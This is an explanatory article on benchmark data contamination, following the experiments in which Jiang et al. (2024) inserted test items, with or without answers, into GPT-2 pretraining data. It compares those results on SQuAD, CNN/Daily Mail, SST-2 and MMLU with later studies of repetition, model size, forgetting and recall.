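# Pretraining GPT-2 on leaked test data: the contamination experiments of Jiang et al. (2024)

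## The question and the design of the experiments

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first pretrain it by running a very large body of text, most of it from the web, through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gets better at predicting each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then measure what the model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed and usually public collections of test items with known answers, such as exam questions or sentences from film reviews that the model has to classify as positive or negative.

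Data contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items in a model's training data. It can happen when people copy public test items onto web pages that are later used for training. A benchmark score is useful mainly as an estimate of how a model would do on items it has never seen. If the items were in the training data, a correct answer may reflect either the skill being tested or recall, and the score is the same in both cases. A leak may also have no effect on the score, since an item that occurs once among billions of tokens may leave no usable trace. Interpreting a contaminated score therefore requires knowing how much of the test leaked and how many points the leak added, which is much harder to determine.

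### How developers checked before 2024

OpenAI ran into the problem with GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model. Its researchers tried to remove benchmark items from the data before training, but a bug left some of the overlap in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how they sorted the test items instead. They flagged every item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data (shorter items had to match whole), called the rest clean, and compared GPT-3's score on the clean items with its score on the full benchmark. For most benchmarks the two scores were close, and the researchers took this to mean that contamination had had little effect on them.

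This is evaluation-level analysis, in which the developer trains one model, then sorts the test items by their overlap with the training data and compares the model's scores across the groups. Google did this for its PaLM models and Meta for Llama 2, each with its own rule for what counts as overlap. Meta's researchers wrote in *Llama 2* (2023) that it had become "inevitable" for models to be trained on some evaluation data. Developers mostly found modest effects this way. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) lists past results with gains of 1 to 2.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and −0.6 to 4.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM. Meta still used evaluation-level analysis in July 2024, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), estimating the gain from contamination by comparing scores on the clean part of a benchmark with scores on the whole.

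The clean items may be easier or harder than the others for reasons unrelated to leakage. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this problem, and it complicated their result on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the clean items, as it would if contamination had raised its overall score, but a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, but they could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk. The method could also miss contamination if memorization raised the score on leaked items but the clean items were easier.

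A shared run of words also shows very little about what leaked. OpenAI's rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found the source passages in the training data every time, but never the questions and answers. In the training data they found 132 test items from the Winograd benchmark (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun), though in a different format from the one used to test the model. These findings left open whether reading a passage helps a model that hasn't seen the question, and whether a leaked item helps when the test presents it in a different format. Training one model with the leak and another without it can answer both questions, which sorting one model's results can't really do.

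### Leaking test items on purpose

In pretraining-level analysis, researchers change the training data, train the model again, and compare the scores. Each benchmark item serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter if some items are easier than others. Every condition requires a new pretraining run, which is why such work uses small models.

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, had already run a similar experiment. They pretrained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words rather than predict the next word, on Wikipedia text mixed with labeled items from sentiment and inference benchmarks, leaking a random half of each test set. They defined memorization as how much better the pretrained model filled in the correct labels for leaked items than for the others. Then they fine-tuned the model, training it further on the benchmark's own training set, and tested it in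 the ordinary way. How much better it still did on the leaked half was their measure of exploitation.

A model can memorize leaked labels without exploiting them to score higher on the test. With 200 copies of a five-way sentiment benchmark in a corpus of 60 million Wikipedia tokens, memorization reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorization was still 15%, but exploitation was below 1%.

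That left open how contamination affects GPT-type models, which people usually test by prompting, without fine-tuning. It also left open the case OpenAI had found in its reading benchmarks, where the text leaked without the answers, since Magar and Schwartz always leaked both. Minhao Jiang and six colleagues, among them Ken Ziyu Liu, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, took up both questions in their January 2024 preprint, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, which this account follows throughout. They asked how deliberately adding test items to the pretraining data, with and without the answers, changes a model's scores, and how the effect varies with the number of copies. They also asked whether the n-gram rules in developers' reports (an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens) identify the contamination that matters.

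The version for workshops at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has a different title, *Does Data Contamination Make a Difference?* (2024), but the same abstract, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Liu presented it in Vienna on May 11, 2024, at a workshop on data problems for foundation models, where ICLR's schedule lists it as the first of six best-paper talks. It was also a poster at a second ICLR workshop, on the mathematical and empirical understanding of foundation models. According to Schaeffer's web page on the study, which also mentions the best paper award, Schaeffer proposed the main question and some of the experiments, including the one that raises the number of copies, but did not help to run them.

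### What a leaked item looks like

The central comparison is between two kinds of leak. In text contamination, only the input text of the test items is in the training data. In ground-truth contamination, the input text, the evaluation prompt and the correct answer are all there. Here is an invented item in the style of the film-review benchmark, as it would appear in the corpus:

| Condition | What the training data contain |
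|---|---|
| Original model | nothing added |
| Text contamination | *two hours of fog, and the ending explains none of it* |
| Ground-truth contamination | *two hours of fog, and the ending explains none of it* It is negative |

The words "It is" come from one of the prompts that Jiang et al. used in testing, so in the ground-truth condition the training data contain the item in much the same form as the test, with the answer filled in. Text contamination corresponds roughly to what OpenAI found in its reading benchmarks. The distinction between the two conditions is a little less clear for multiple-choice questions, because the answer choices count as part of the input text. The training data then include the correct answer even under text contamination, but without marking it as correct.

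Magar and Schwartz could compare leaked with unleaked items inside a single model, whereas Jiang and colleagues compare a model pretrained with the leak to an "original model" that they pretrained on the same corpus with nothing inserted. This comparison measures how a leak changes the score, but it doesn't by itself show why the score rises. A model trained on tens of thousands of solved items may have stored the answers, or it may have learned how the task works and what an answer should look like.

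### Models and training text

Most of the experiments use GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter version of an OpenAI design from 2019. The trained GPT-2 models that OpenAI released can't serve as the baseline, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what was in their training data. Jiang et al. therefore trained all their models from scratch. They used a sample of 1.95 million documents, or 3.3 billion tokens, from the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of varied text.

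The size of the corpus follows from a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022, which estimate the best balance between model size and amount of text for a fixed amount of computation. Training at that ratio is compute-optimal. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares several authors with this one, calls going beyond it "overtraining". For GPT-2-small, 20 tokens per parameter is about 2.5 billion tokens. The actual corpus works out at about 27 per parameter, which is somewhat higher but still close.

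Jiang et al. trained GPT-2-small for one pass over its corpus, so the contamination factor (the number of copies of the test items they put into the training data) equals the number of times the model is trained on each item. With several passes, that number would be higher than the factor. Magar and Schwartz trained for one pass for the same reason.

In the main experiments, Jiang et al. repeated each training run with three random seeds. The seed determines the random parts of a run, such as the network's starting values, so using three gives at least a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Three is a small number, but many pretraining studies use only one.

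Jiang et al. also trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on 19.8 billion tokens (about 26 per parameter). Their resources limited them to one seed, two of the four tasks, and ground-truth contamination. They used a contamination factor of 60. The corpus is six times the size of the GPT-2-small corpus, so 60 copies make up the same share of it as 10 copies do of the smaller one. They fixed the number of training steps in advance instead of making exactly one pass, so the number of copies in the corpus is a less exact measure of how many times the test data appeared in training.

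### Four tasks and their scores

| Benchmark | Items | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | sort film-review sentences into positive and negative | accuracy, over ten prompts |
| MMLU | 14,042 | choose one of four answers to an exam question | accuracy |
| SQuAD | 10,570 | answer a question about a passage | F1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 11,490 | summarize a news article | ROUGE and UniEval |

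The SST-2 items come from the benchmark's training split, which is harmless here because the original model has trained on neither split and the authors decide what leaks. To score an item, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two labels after the sentence and the prompt, and take the likelier label as its answer. They use ten differently worded prompts because models this small are very sensitive to wording. OpenAI's public GPT-2-small checkpoint scores between 45% and 56% on the same sentences depending on the prompt, where random guessing would score about 50%. With a single prompt, that variation could easily hide a gain of two or three points from a leak.

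Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects. A model of this size is unlikely to do much better on its own, so the benchmark mostly shows whether leaked test data can raise its score above chance.

For SQuAD the model writes its answer freely, and the F1 score measures the overlap in tokens with the reference answer. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's tokens that are in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference that the model produced:

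$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Marie Curie in Paris", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is about 0.67. Partly correct answers receive some credit, and a model that gives the right answer but keeps writing gets a lower score.

Summaries are harder to grade, and Jiang et al. use two kinds of score. ROUGE measures how much a generated summary overlaps with a human-written one, by counting shared single words (ROUGE-1), shared pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2), or the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order (ROUGE-L). UniEval is a trained model that rates a summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance and gives an overall mark. Ming Zhong, one of the paper's seven authors, was also the lead author of UniEval. ROUGE scores depend on the reuse of particular words, so a model that has absorbed the reference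 summaries could score higher without writing better summaries, which is a reason to check whether the ROUGE and UniEval scores change together.

In two of the four tasks, the model has to write text. Schaeffer and colleagues later grouped the study with work on classification and multiple choice, and listed SQuAD as multiple-choice and CNN/Daily Mail as fill-in-the-middle. These labels don't match how the 2024 experiments scored the two benchmarks. Jiang et al. moved a fifth benchmark, the news-topic collection AG News, to an appendix. Its results did not follow the main pattern.

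It is unclear whether Jiang et al. put all four test sets into one corpus or made a separate corpus for each. The GPT-2-large results list both summarization and MMLU scores in a single row for the contaminated model, which suggests a shared corpus, but the row could also combine two models under one label. For GPT-2-small, the basic comparison (three conditions, three seeds) would take nine training runs with a shared corpus and 27 with separate ones. With separate corpora, a change in the SST-2 score must come from leaked SST-2 items or from chance, whereas a model trained on a shared corpus has also been trained on thousands of leaked news articles, reading passages and exam questions, so some of the change on any one benchmark could come from the other three.

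## What one copy of the test items did to scores

In the basic experiment, Jiang and colleagues added a single copy of the test items to the pretraining data for GPT-2-small. The table gives the mean scores, with the standard deviation over the three seeds after the ± sign. OpenAI released only one GPT-2-small checkpoint, so the last column has no standard deviation.

| Benchmark and score | Original model | Text contamination | Ground-truth contamination | Public checkpoint |
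|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 9.07 ± 0.19 | 9.78 ± 0.12 | 11.45 ± 0.58 | 15.09 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 | 24.76 ± 1.33 | 26.84 ± 0.45 | 28.80 ± 0.08 | 27.97 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, UniEval overall | 0.597 ± 0.010 | 0.617 ± 0.008 | 0.700 ± 0.015 | 0.673 |
| SST-2, accuracy (%) | 48.34 ± 2.32 | 54.89 ± 0.80 | 51.02 ± 0.35 | 52.06 |
| MMLU, accuracy (%) | 22.87 ± 0.09 | 23.03 ± 0.05 | 23.13 ± 0.09 | 23.0 |

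Average scores went up in both conditions on all four benchmarks. On SQuAD, leaking the text added 0.71 points, and leaking the answers as well added 2.38. On CNN/Daily Mail, the ROUGE-1 gains were 2.08 and 4.04 points, and the overall UniEval score rose by 0.02 and 0.10. Jiang and colleagues concluded that leaked answers generally matter more than leaked text, especially in tasks where the model has to follow a prompt and write something. In the abstract on Schaeffer's web page, they wrote that text contamination "does not show such enhancement", which is a bit too strong given the 0.71-point gain on SQuAD.

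For summarization, a leaked item consisted of the article, the prompt "TL;DR:" and the human-written summary. Adding one copy of each of the 11,490 items raised the small model's scores above those of OpenAI's own GPT-2-small. On ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L it matched GPT-2-medium, which has almost three times as many parameters. It scored well below GPT-2-medium on UniEval (0.70 against 0.77), so the ROUGE scores probably overstate how good its summaries were. But its UniEval score also rose, so the gain isn't just an artifact of counting shared words. Text contamination had a less consistent effect, raising ROUGE but slightly lowering the UniEval scores for coherence and relevance, by less than the variation between seeds.

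### Which gains are larger than chance

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, criticized the 2024 experiments for comparing averages of only three runs without a significance test. (They also wrote that the experiments included leaks of the answers alone, which they did not.) The published means and standard deviations allow a rough check. With three runs in each condition and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference between two means is

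$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}$$

With so few runs, a difference has to reach three or four standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On SQuAD, the ground-truth model scores 2.38 points higher than the original model. The standard error of that difference is about 0.35, so the gain is nearly seven standard errors. The ground-truth model also beats the text model by about five standard errors on SQuAD and about seven on ROUGE-1. The text model's gain over the original model on SQuAD is small but exceeds five standard errors. Its gain on ROUGE-1 is only 2.6 standard errors and could easily be noise.

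The larger SQuAD gain isn't very big either. A rise of 2.38 F1 points over 10,570 questions is equivalent to answering about 250 more questions perfectly, even though the model's training data contained every question with its answer.

On MMLU, the original model scores 22.87% and the ground-truth model 23.13%. Random guessing would average 25%, and always answering A would score 22.95%, because A is correct for 3,222 of the 14,042 questions. The gain of 0.26 points equals about 37 questions, though the score may be an average over MMLU's 57 subjects, in which case a question in a small subject counts for more. The gain is about 3.5 standard errors, so the leak may well have changed something, but runs would also vary this little if the models gave nearly the same answer to every question. OpenAI's public checkpoints, including the one with 774 million parameters, score between 23.0% and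 23.6%.

Jiang and colleagues thought it noteworthy that contamination improved the score at all on such a hard task. A more natural reading is that none of these models could do the task, and one copy of the answers didn't help enough to matter. The corpus contained all 14,042 questions with the correct answers marked, but the model retained almost nothing it could use in the test.

On SST-2, GPT-2 scored higher when its pretraining data included only the text of the test items (54.89%) than when it included the text with answers (51.02%). Jiang and colleagues suggested that classification depends mostly on understanding the input text, so leaked prompts and answers matter less. The prompts and answers might even add noise, since the sentences are short and the model is sensitive to prompt wording.

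A shift toward one label could produce the same differences. Of the 67,349 sentences, 29,780 are negative, so a model would score 44.2% by calling every sentence negative and 55.8% by calling every sentence positive. The paper's appendix lists scores for each of the ten prompts, and the original model gets between 43.0% and 44.5% on every one, about what it would get by calling nearly everything negative. Switching to calling nearly everything positive would add more than 11 points even if the model couldn't recognize sentiment at all, and no average in the table reaches 55.8%.

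The appendix also contradicts the main result. Its scores, averaged over the ten prompts, are 43.9% for the original model, 49.8% for text contamination and 52.0% for ground-truth contamination, so here the answers help more than the text alone. The same calculation for OpenAI's checkpoint gives 52.05%, which matches the main table, so the averaging doesn't cause the discrepancy. The appendix models can't be among the three seeds either. With three runs, no single run can lie more than √2 standard deviations from their mean. For text contamination that is about 1.1 points, and 49.8% is five points below the mean of 54.89%. The appendix scores presumably come from other training runs. Since the exception appears in only one of the two sets of results, it may not need an explanation.

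A weak effect of leaked answers would not be surprising on this benchmark. Each sentence went into the corpus with only one of the ten test prompts, chosen at random, so the model never saw it with the other nine.

This leaves SQuAD and CNN/Daily Mail as the main evidence that leaked answers raise scores more than leaked text.

### AG News and the question of a clean baseline

The original model already scored higher on AG News than OpenAI's public checkpoints, and neither text nor ground-truth contamination raised the score much. Jiang and colleagues guessed that the original model had already trained on AG News material in their sample of the Pile, and that another copy therefore made little difference.

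The guess is plausible. But if the original model had already trained on AG News, it may have trained on parts of the other benchmarks too, and then the measured gains understate how much a leak raises the scores of a model that has never seen the items. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, faulted earlier contamination experiments, including this one, for not first making sure the baseline model was uncontaminated. They found about 10% of their own translation test items in their training data and dropped those items from the test.

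### Recalled answers or practice at the task

A model trained on thousands of articles followed by "TL;DR:" and a summary has practiced writing summaries after that prompt. In SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, a model can learn to copy out a short phrase and stop, which raises its F1 score whether or not it remembers the answer to any particular question. To separate recall from practice, Jiang and colleagues would have had to train another model on the same number of solved items from the same source that were not in the test, which they did not do.

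A few months later, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) ran experiments with both SQuAD and CNN/Daily Mail in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They continued pretraining OpenAI's GPT-2-large on either test items or an equal number of other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned it on a separate training set. The baseline was only fine-tuned.

| Benchmark and score | Baseline | Leaked test items | Other items from the same dataset |
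|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 | 27.22 | 29.84 | 29.81 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 55.72 | 65.07 | 64.52 |
| Children's Book Test, F1 | 19.84 | 53.91 | 45.06 |

Practice accounted for nearly all of the gain on the two benchmarks behind the 2024 result. But on the Children's Book Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about story passages, scores were almost nine points higher on the leaked items than on the others, so recall can matter even for a GPT-2 model.

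This result doesn't transfer directly to GPT-2-small, because fine-tuning may have hidden some of the recall. Yang and colleagues found that leaked pairs of inputs and outputs made no significant difference to a small GPT-2 model on coding tasks after extensive fine-tuning. With little or no fine-tuning, the same kind of leak raised the model's scores by 73% on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference. But that model had trained for 20 passes over its corpus, so it had seen each leaked pair 20 times. GPT-2-small gained almost nothing on MMLU after a single copy, which suggests practice rather than recall, since practice helps little on a task the model can't do.

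Larger models do recall answers. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted translation test items into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The items appeared as full pairs in the test's prompt format, as source texts alone or as target texts alone. The researchers continued training a partly trained baseline on the altered data rather than training each model from scratch, which saved more than half of the computation and kept everything else the same. Full pairs inflated BLEU scores (which run from 0 to 100) by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger. Source or target texts alone produced smaller and inconsistent changes.

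Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the same models on the following year's translation items, which they hadn't inserted. If the leaked pairs had simply taught the models to translate better, scores on the new items should have risen too. With one-sided leaks, scores on the two test sets changed by about the same amount. With full pairs, the average improvement was up to 26 points larger on the leaked items than on the new ones, so most of the inflation in the strongest cases was specific to the leaked items. These figures are maxima across settings with up to 100 copies, so they aren't comparable with the single copy in the GPT-2 experiment. All the results come from one random starting point and one ordering of the data, because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

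*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separates recall from practice within a single model. The team pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on data that included each test item a randomly chosen number of times, from zero to 256. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and PIQA. On items with zero copies, these models mostly did no better than models trained without any test items, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. One copy can therefore help by recall alone. The 100-billion-token corpus was about 30 times the size of the GPT-2-small corpus, so the solved items were probably too sparse to offer much practice.

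### Pairing and format

Wei and colleagues always included the answers for these standard benchmarks, so their results can't be used to isolate the effect of text alone. Yang and colleagues tested inputs with and without their answers, using code from the published training data of LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion). They built test items from this code and compared each model's scores on them with its scores on versions with some names changed. When only the input had been in the training data, there was no significant difference. When a description and its code had appeared together, BLEU was higher on the original items, by 4.4 points for LLaMA and 2.4 for StarCoder. This fits the 2024 result, though each comparison uses only about 100 items, and the significance tests are based on five repetitions of the models' answers to the same items.

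The effect is less clear when the two halves of a test item leak separately, as they might if a benchmark stores questions and answers in different files. Yang and colleagues found significantly higher BLEU scores for both large models when translating from C# to Java, but not in the other direction, and attributed this to coincidence, perhaps too quickly. Kocyigit and colleagues tried a similar split with a single copy inserted late in training. Including the source and target as separate texts inflated scores more than including the target alone, and the inflation was greater when both were in the same training batch. Prompted pairs had the largest effect.

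The format of a leaked item can affect scores even when the leak includes the answer. Wei and colleagues leaked items from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it, either as completed sentences or as multiple-choice questions. When the test used the other format, the models did worse on leaked items than on items they had never seen. They also did worse on the twin of a leaked sentence, which is nearly identical but has the opposite answer. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded MMLU questions with the answers, and those models scored no better than chance on the original questions.

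Palavalli and colleagues saw something similar on SQuAD. Leaking the questions and answers without the passages lowered F1 to 51.93, almost four points below the baseline. Their other alterations, such as replacing the reference answers with answers written by GPT-3.5, left most of the gain intact, so a leak doesn't have to match the test exactly to raise scores. They also defined contamination more narrowly, counting only leaks that carry information about the answers. They consider pretraining on test inputs alone a legitimate way of adapting a model to a domain. By that definition, one of the two conditions in the 2024 comparison isn't contamination, although the distinction between the conditions stays the same.

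Leaks that include the answers in the benchmark's own format do occur in practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a study from November 2026, covers four public base models (models that have had only pretraining) and 20 benchmarks. In that study, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order and with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a typo from the benchmark in the first of those four.

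## What repetition and model size changed

A web corpus may contain many copies of the same benchmark. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2-small on corpora with up to 20 copies of the test items, again with and without the answers. On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose at first but began to fall at around 10 copies, and at 20 copies some were lower than the original model's. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE kept rising with the number of copies, while the overall UniEval score rose and then fell.

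These curves are highest in the middle, so they form an inverted U, though Jiang et al. called the effect "U-shaped". AG News was again an exception, with its lowest score at 3 copies.

The paper gives these results only as curves. Neither the caption nor the text mentions error bars or the number of seeds behind each point, so it's hard to tell whether the downturn is due to chance. SST-2 and MMLU are also weak evidence for the downturn, because the one-copy scores on both were close to what a model would get by favoring one label. The split between ROUGE and UniEval is easier to believe. Jiang and colleagues attributed it to ROUGE's reliance on shared wording.

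### GPT-2-large with 60 copies

In the GPT-2-large run, 60 copies of the test items with their answers made up the same share of the corpus as 10 copies did for GPT-2-small.

| Score | GPT-2-small: gain from 1 copy | GPT-2-large: original | GPT-2-large: 60 copies | GPT-2-large: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 4.04 | 27.47 | 28.43 | 0.96 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.32 | 9.67 | 10.85 | 1.18 |
| UniEval overall | 0.103 | 0.689 | 0.712 | 0.023 |
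| MMLU, accuracy (%) | 0.26 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 1.0 |

The impact on the larger model looks rather weak, although Jiang and colleagues considered it clear. With only one seed, chance variation can't be measured directly, and the ROUGE-1 gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.33 among the three original GPT-2-small models. The contaminated large model also had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 score than the small model with a single copy (28.43 against 28.80). The MMLU gain amounts to about 140 questions and leaves the model below the 25% expected from guessing.

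The fairest comparison would be with GPT-2-small at 10 copies, but the paper doesn't print scores for that point. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was also five times lower for the large model. That may have weakened memorization, so the run can't really show how model size changes the effect of a leak.

### Steadily rising scores in later experiments

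Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, varied model size and the number of copies much more systematically. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and removed near-duplicates. They then split the questions into groups, inserted each group a different number of times at random positions in the training data, and held out 10,000 questions entirely. A single model could then show the effect of every dose. The table gives its accuracy in percent for models with compute-optimal training. (The paper gives the third dose as 36 in the text and 32 in the table.)

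| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

In all four models, accuracy rose with every increase in the number of copies. Four copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 6 points and the 774-million-parameter model's by almost 16, even though the larger model's corpus was more than six times as big. In preliminary runs, a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error, so Bordt and colleagues left single copies out of the main experiments.

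*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reanalyzes the HUBBLE models of Wei and colleagues and also finds that scores increase with the number of leaked copies, across model and corpus sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was more sensitive to a few copies than the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion, which showed large effects only with many copies. On PIQA, the gain leveled off early.

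### Possible reasons for the downturn

The choice of baseline could explain part of the disagreement. Bordt and colleagues compare leaked and held-out questions within one model. If the repeated data made that model worse at everything, both scores would drop, and the difference between them might not show the decline. Jiang et al. compare the contaminated model with the original, so a general decline would lower the contaminated model's score and could outweigh any gain from memorization.

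Schaeffer and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the training tokens 100 times significantly degraded generalization. The repeated text made up about a tenth of the training data. The share in the 2024 experiments may have been close to that. If a news article and its summary take up roughly 1,000 tokens, 20 copies of the CNN/Daily Mail test set add about 230 million tokens, or 7% of the original corpus. If all four test sets were in one corpus, the news articles could have lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks.

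Bordt and colleagues checked for damage and found none. A model that scored over 97% on leaked questions got 42.2% on held-out ones, against 41.9% for a clean model. But their questions are only about 50 tokens each, so even 144 copies of 2,000 questions would total about 14 million tokens, or 0.6% of the smallest model's corpus. The check therefore doesn't rule out damage when leaked text makes up 7% of the corpus. In Jiang and colleagues' results, however, UniEval's fluency rating rose almost steadily up to 20 copies, which would be odd if the model's command of language were deteriorating. Jiang and colleagues could have settled the question by testing the contaminated models on unrelated items.

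The form of the answer probably matters too, and the contrast is greatest on MMLU. MMLU questions made up 21.8% of the mix that Bordt and colleagues used. Their 774-million-parameter model got 93.0% of the mix right at 32 copies, so it must have answered at least two-thirds of the leaked MMLU questions correctly, even if it got a perfect score on the other six benchmarks. GPT-2-large, with the same number of parameters and 60 copies, got 23.9% on MMLU.

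Bordt and colleagues leaked the text of the correct answer, then checked whether the model assigned that text a higher probability than the alternatives. In the 2024 experiments, the label was a letter from A to D. A model can learn the text of a question and its four choices very well without linking the question to a single letter, in which case its score stays near chance however many copies are leaked. For SST-2, more copies may have strengthened only what the model learned about the one prompt wording leaked with each sentence.

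The downturn is more likely a product of this setup than a general effect of repetition. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the turning point may depend on model and corpus size, and that the curve may not hold for all datasets.

### Forgetting and dilution

All the GPT-2 models were trained on close to the compute-optimal amount of text, but developers now commonly use many times that amount. Bordt and colleagues found that, with 12 copies of the leaked questions spread through the corpus, a 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points on those questions when it trained on twice the compute-optimal amount. At 15 times the compute-optimal amount, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

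To find out why, they inserted the questions only during an early stretch of training, between one and two times the compute-optimal amount, and then continued with clean text. After one more compute-optimal amount (2.5 billion tokens), every level of repetition still raised accuracy. After five such amounts, even questions seen 144 times gave no advantage. This forgetting required new text. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the loss on leaked questions stayed permanently below the loss on held-out ones.

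Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at each training step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, an update made at step $t_1$ still has this fraction of its original weight at step $t_2$:

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, for example, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this and also occurred without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are only heuristic, since early data also influence later updates.

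They also tested OLMo-7B directly. Inserting four copies of four benchmarks into the training of a partly trained version raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After a further 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. No significant difference remained on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy (school science questions), while HellaSwag and PIQA kept about 2 points each. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as the 1-billion-parameter version, and it needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to lose the same share of the gain.

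Models forget much less of a leak when it is spread over the whole of training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens, seven times the compute-optimal amount, and ran ten experiments in a single training run, including a repeat of the contamination test. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies by 19. The two studies share a lead author, so this isn't an independent replication, but it used a different model family and a larger corpus. The result also fits Bordt and colleagues' earlier observation that models retained questions best when the repetitions were spaced evenly through training.

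In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why contamination had strong effects in small experiments but weak ones when models were overtrained. They argue that how much of a test set a model memorizes depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorizing the test set would reduce its training loss. On this account, the dose is the test set's share of the training tokens, so adding fresh text lowers the dose even if the number of copies stays the same. Three of the paper's six authors, Schaeffer, Liu and Koyejo, had worked on the 2024 experiments.

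This account fits most of the later results, including the greater sensitivity of large models. It doesn't fit the result for GPT-2-large, which barely improved even though it received the same dose as GPT-2-small at 10 copies and had more capacity. The dose alone also can't explain why the effect of leaks early in training fades more than that of evenly spaced ones, since the share of test tokens can be the same.

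### Written solutions to math problems

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*), Schaeffer and colleagues studied tasks that require the model to write a long answer. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions, whose 5,000 test problems take up about 1.4 million tokens. They pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, with one model for each combination of size and number of copies, and kept the total number of training tokens fixed.

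Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies of the test data, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100. Those 100 copies make up about 2% of the training tokens for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest. The highest number of copies fits only into the largest model's corpus, where the copies make up almost two-thirds of the text. The paper reports no drop in scores, but an uncontaminated model of this size solves almost no MATH problems, so general damage to the model could hardly have lowered its score.

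The gain came entirely from recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04%, the same as without contamination. This happened at every dose they tested, including hundreds of copies of the worked solutions.

A single copy did, however, lower the loss on the test set, which measures how little probability the model assigns to each correct next token. If the loss falls from 3.6 to 3.0, for example, the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 2.7% to 5.0%. But the loss is calculated with the correct solution supplied up to each token. In the test the model has to continue from its own output, and one wrong token early on can make the rest wrong. Even at a loss of 0.01 per token, the chance of reproducing a 100-token solution by random sampling is only about $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The loss can therefore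 improve long before the model gets any complete solution right.

The same reasoning explains why scores depend so much on how the model generates text. Schaeffer and colleagues got the high scores by always taking the most likely next token. When they sampled at a temperature of 1, drawing each token according to the model's own probabilities, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models but only about 2 in lightly contaminated ones.

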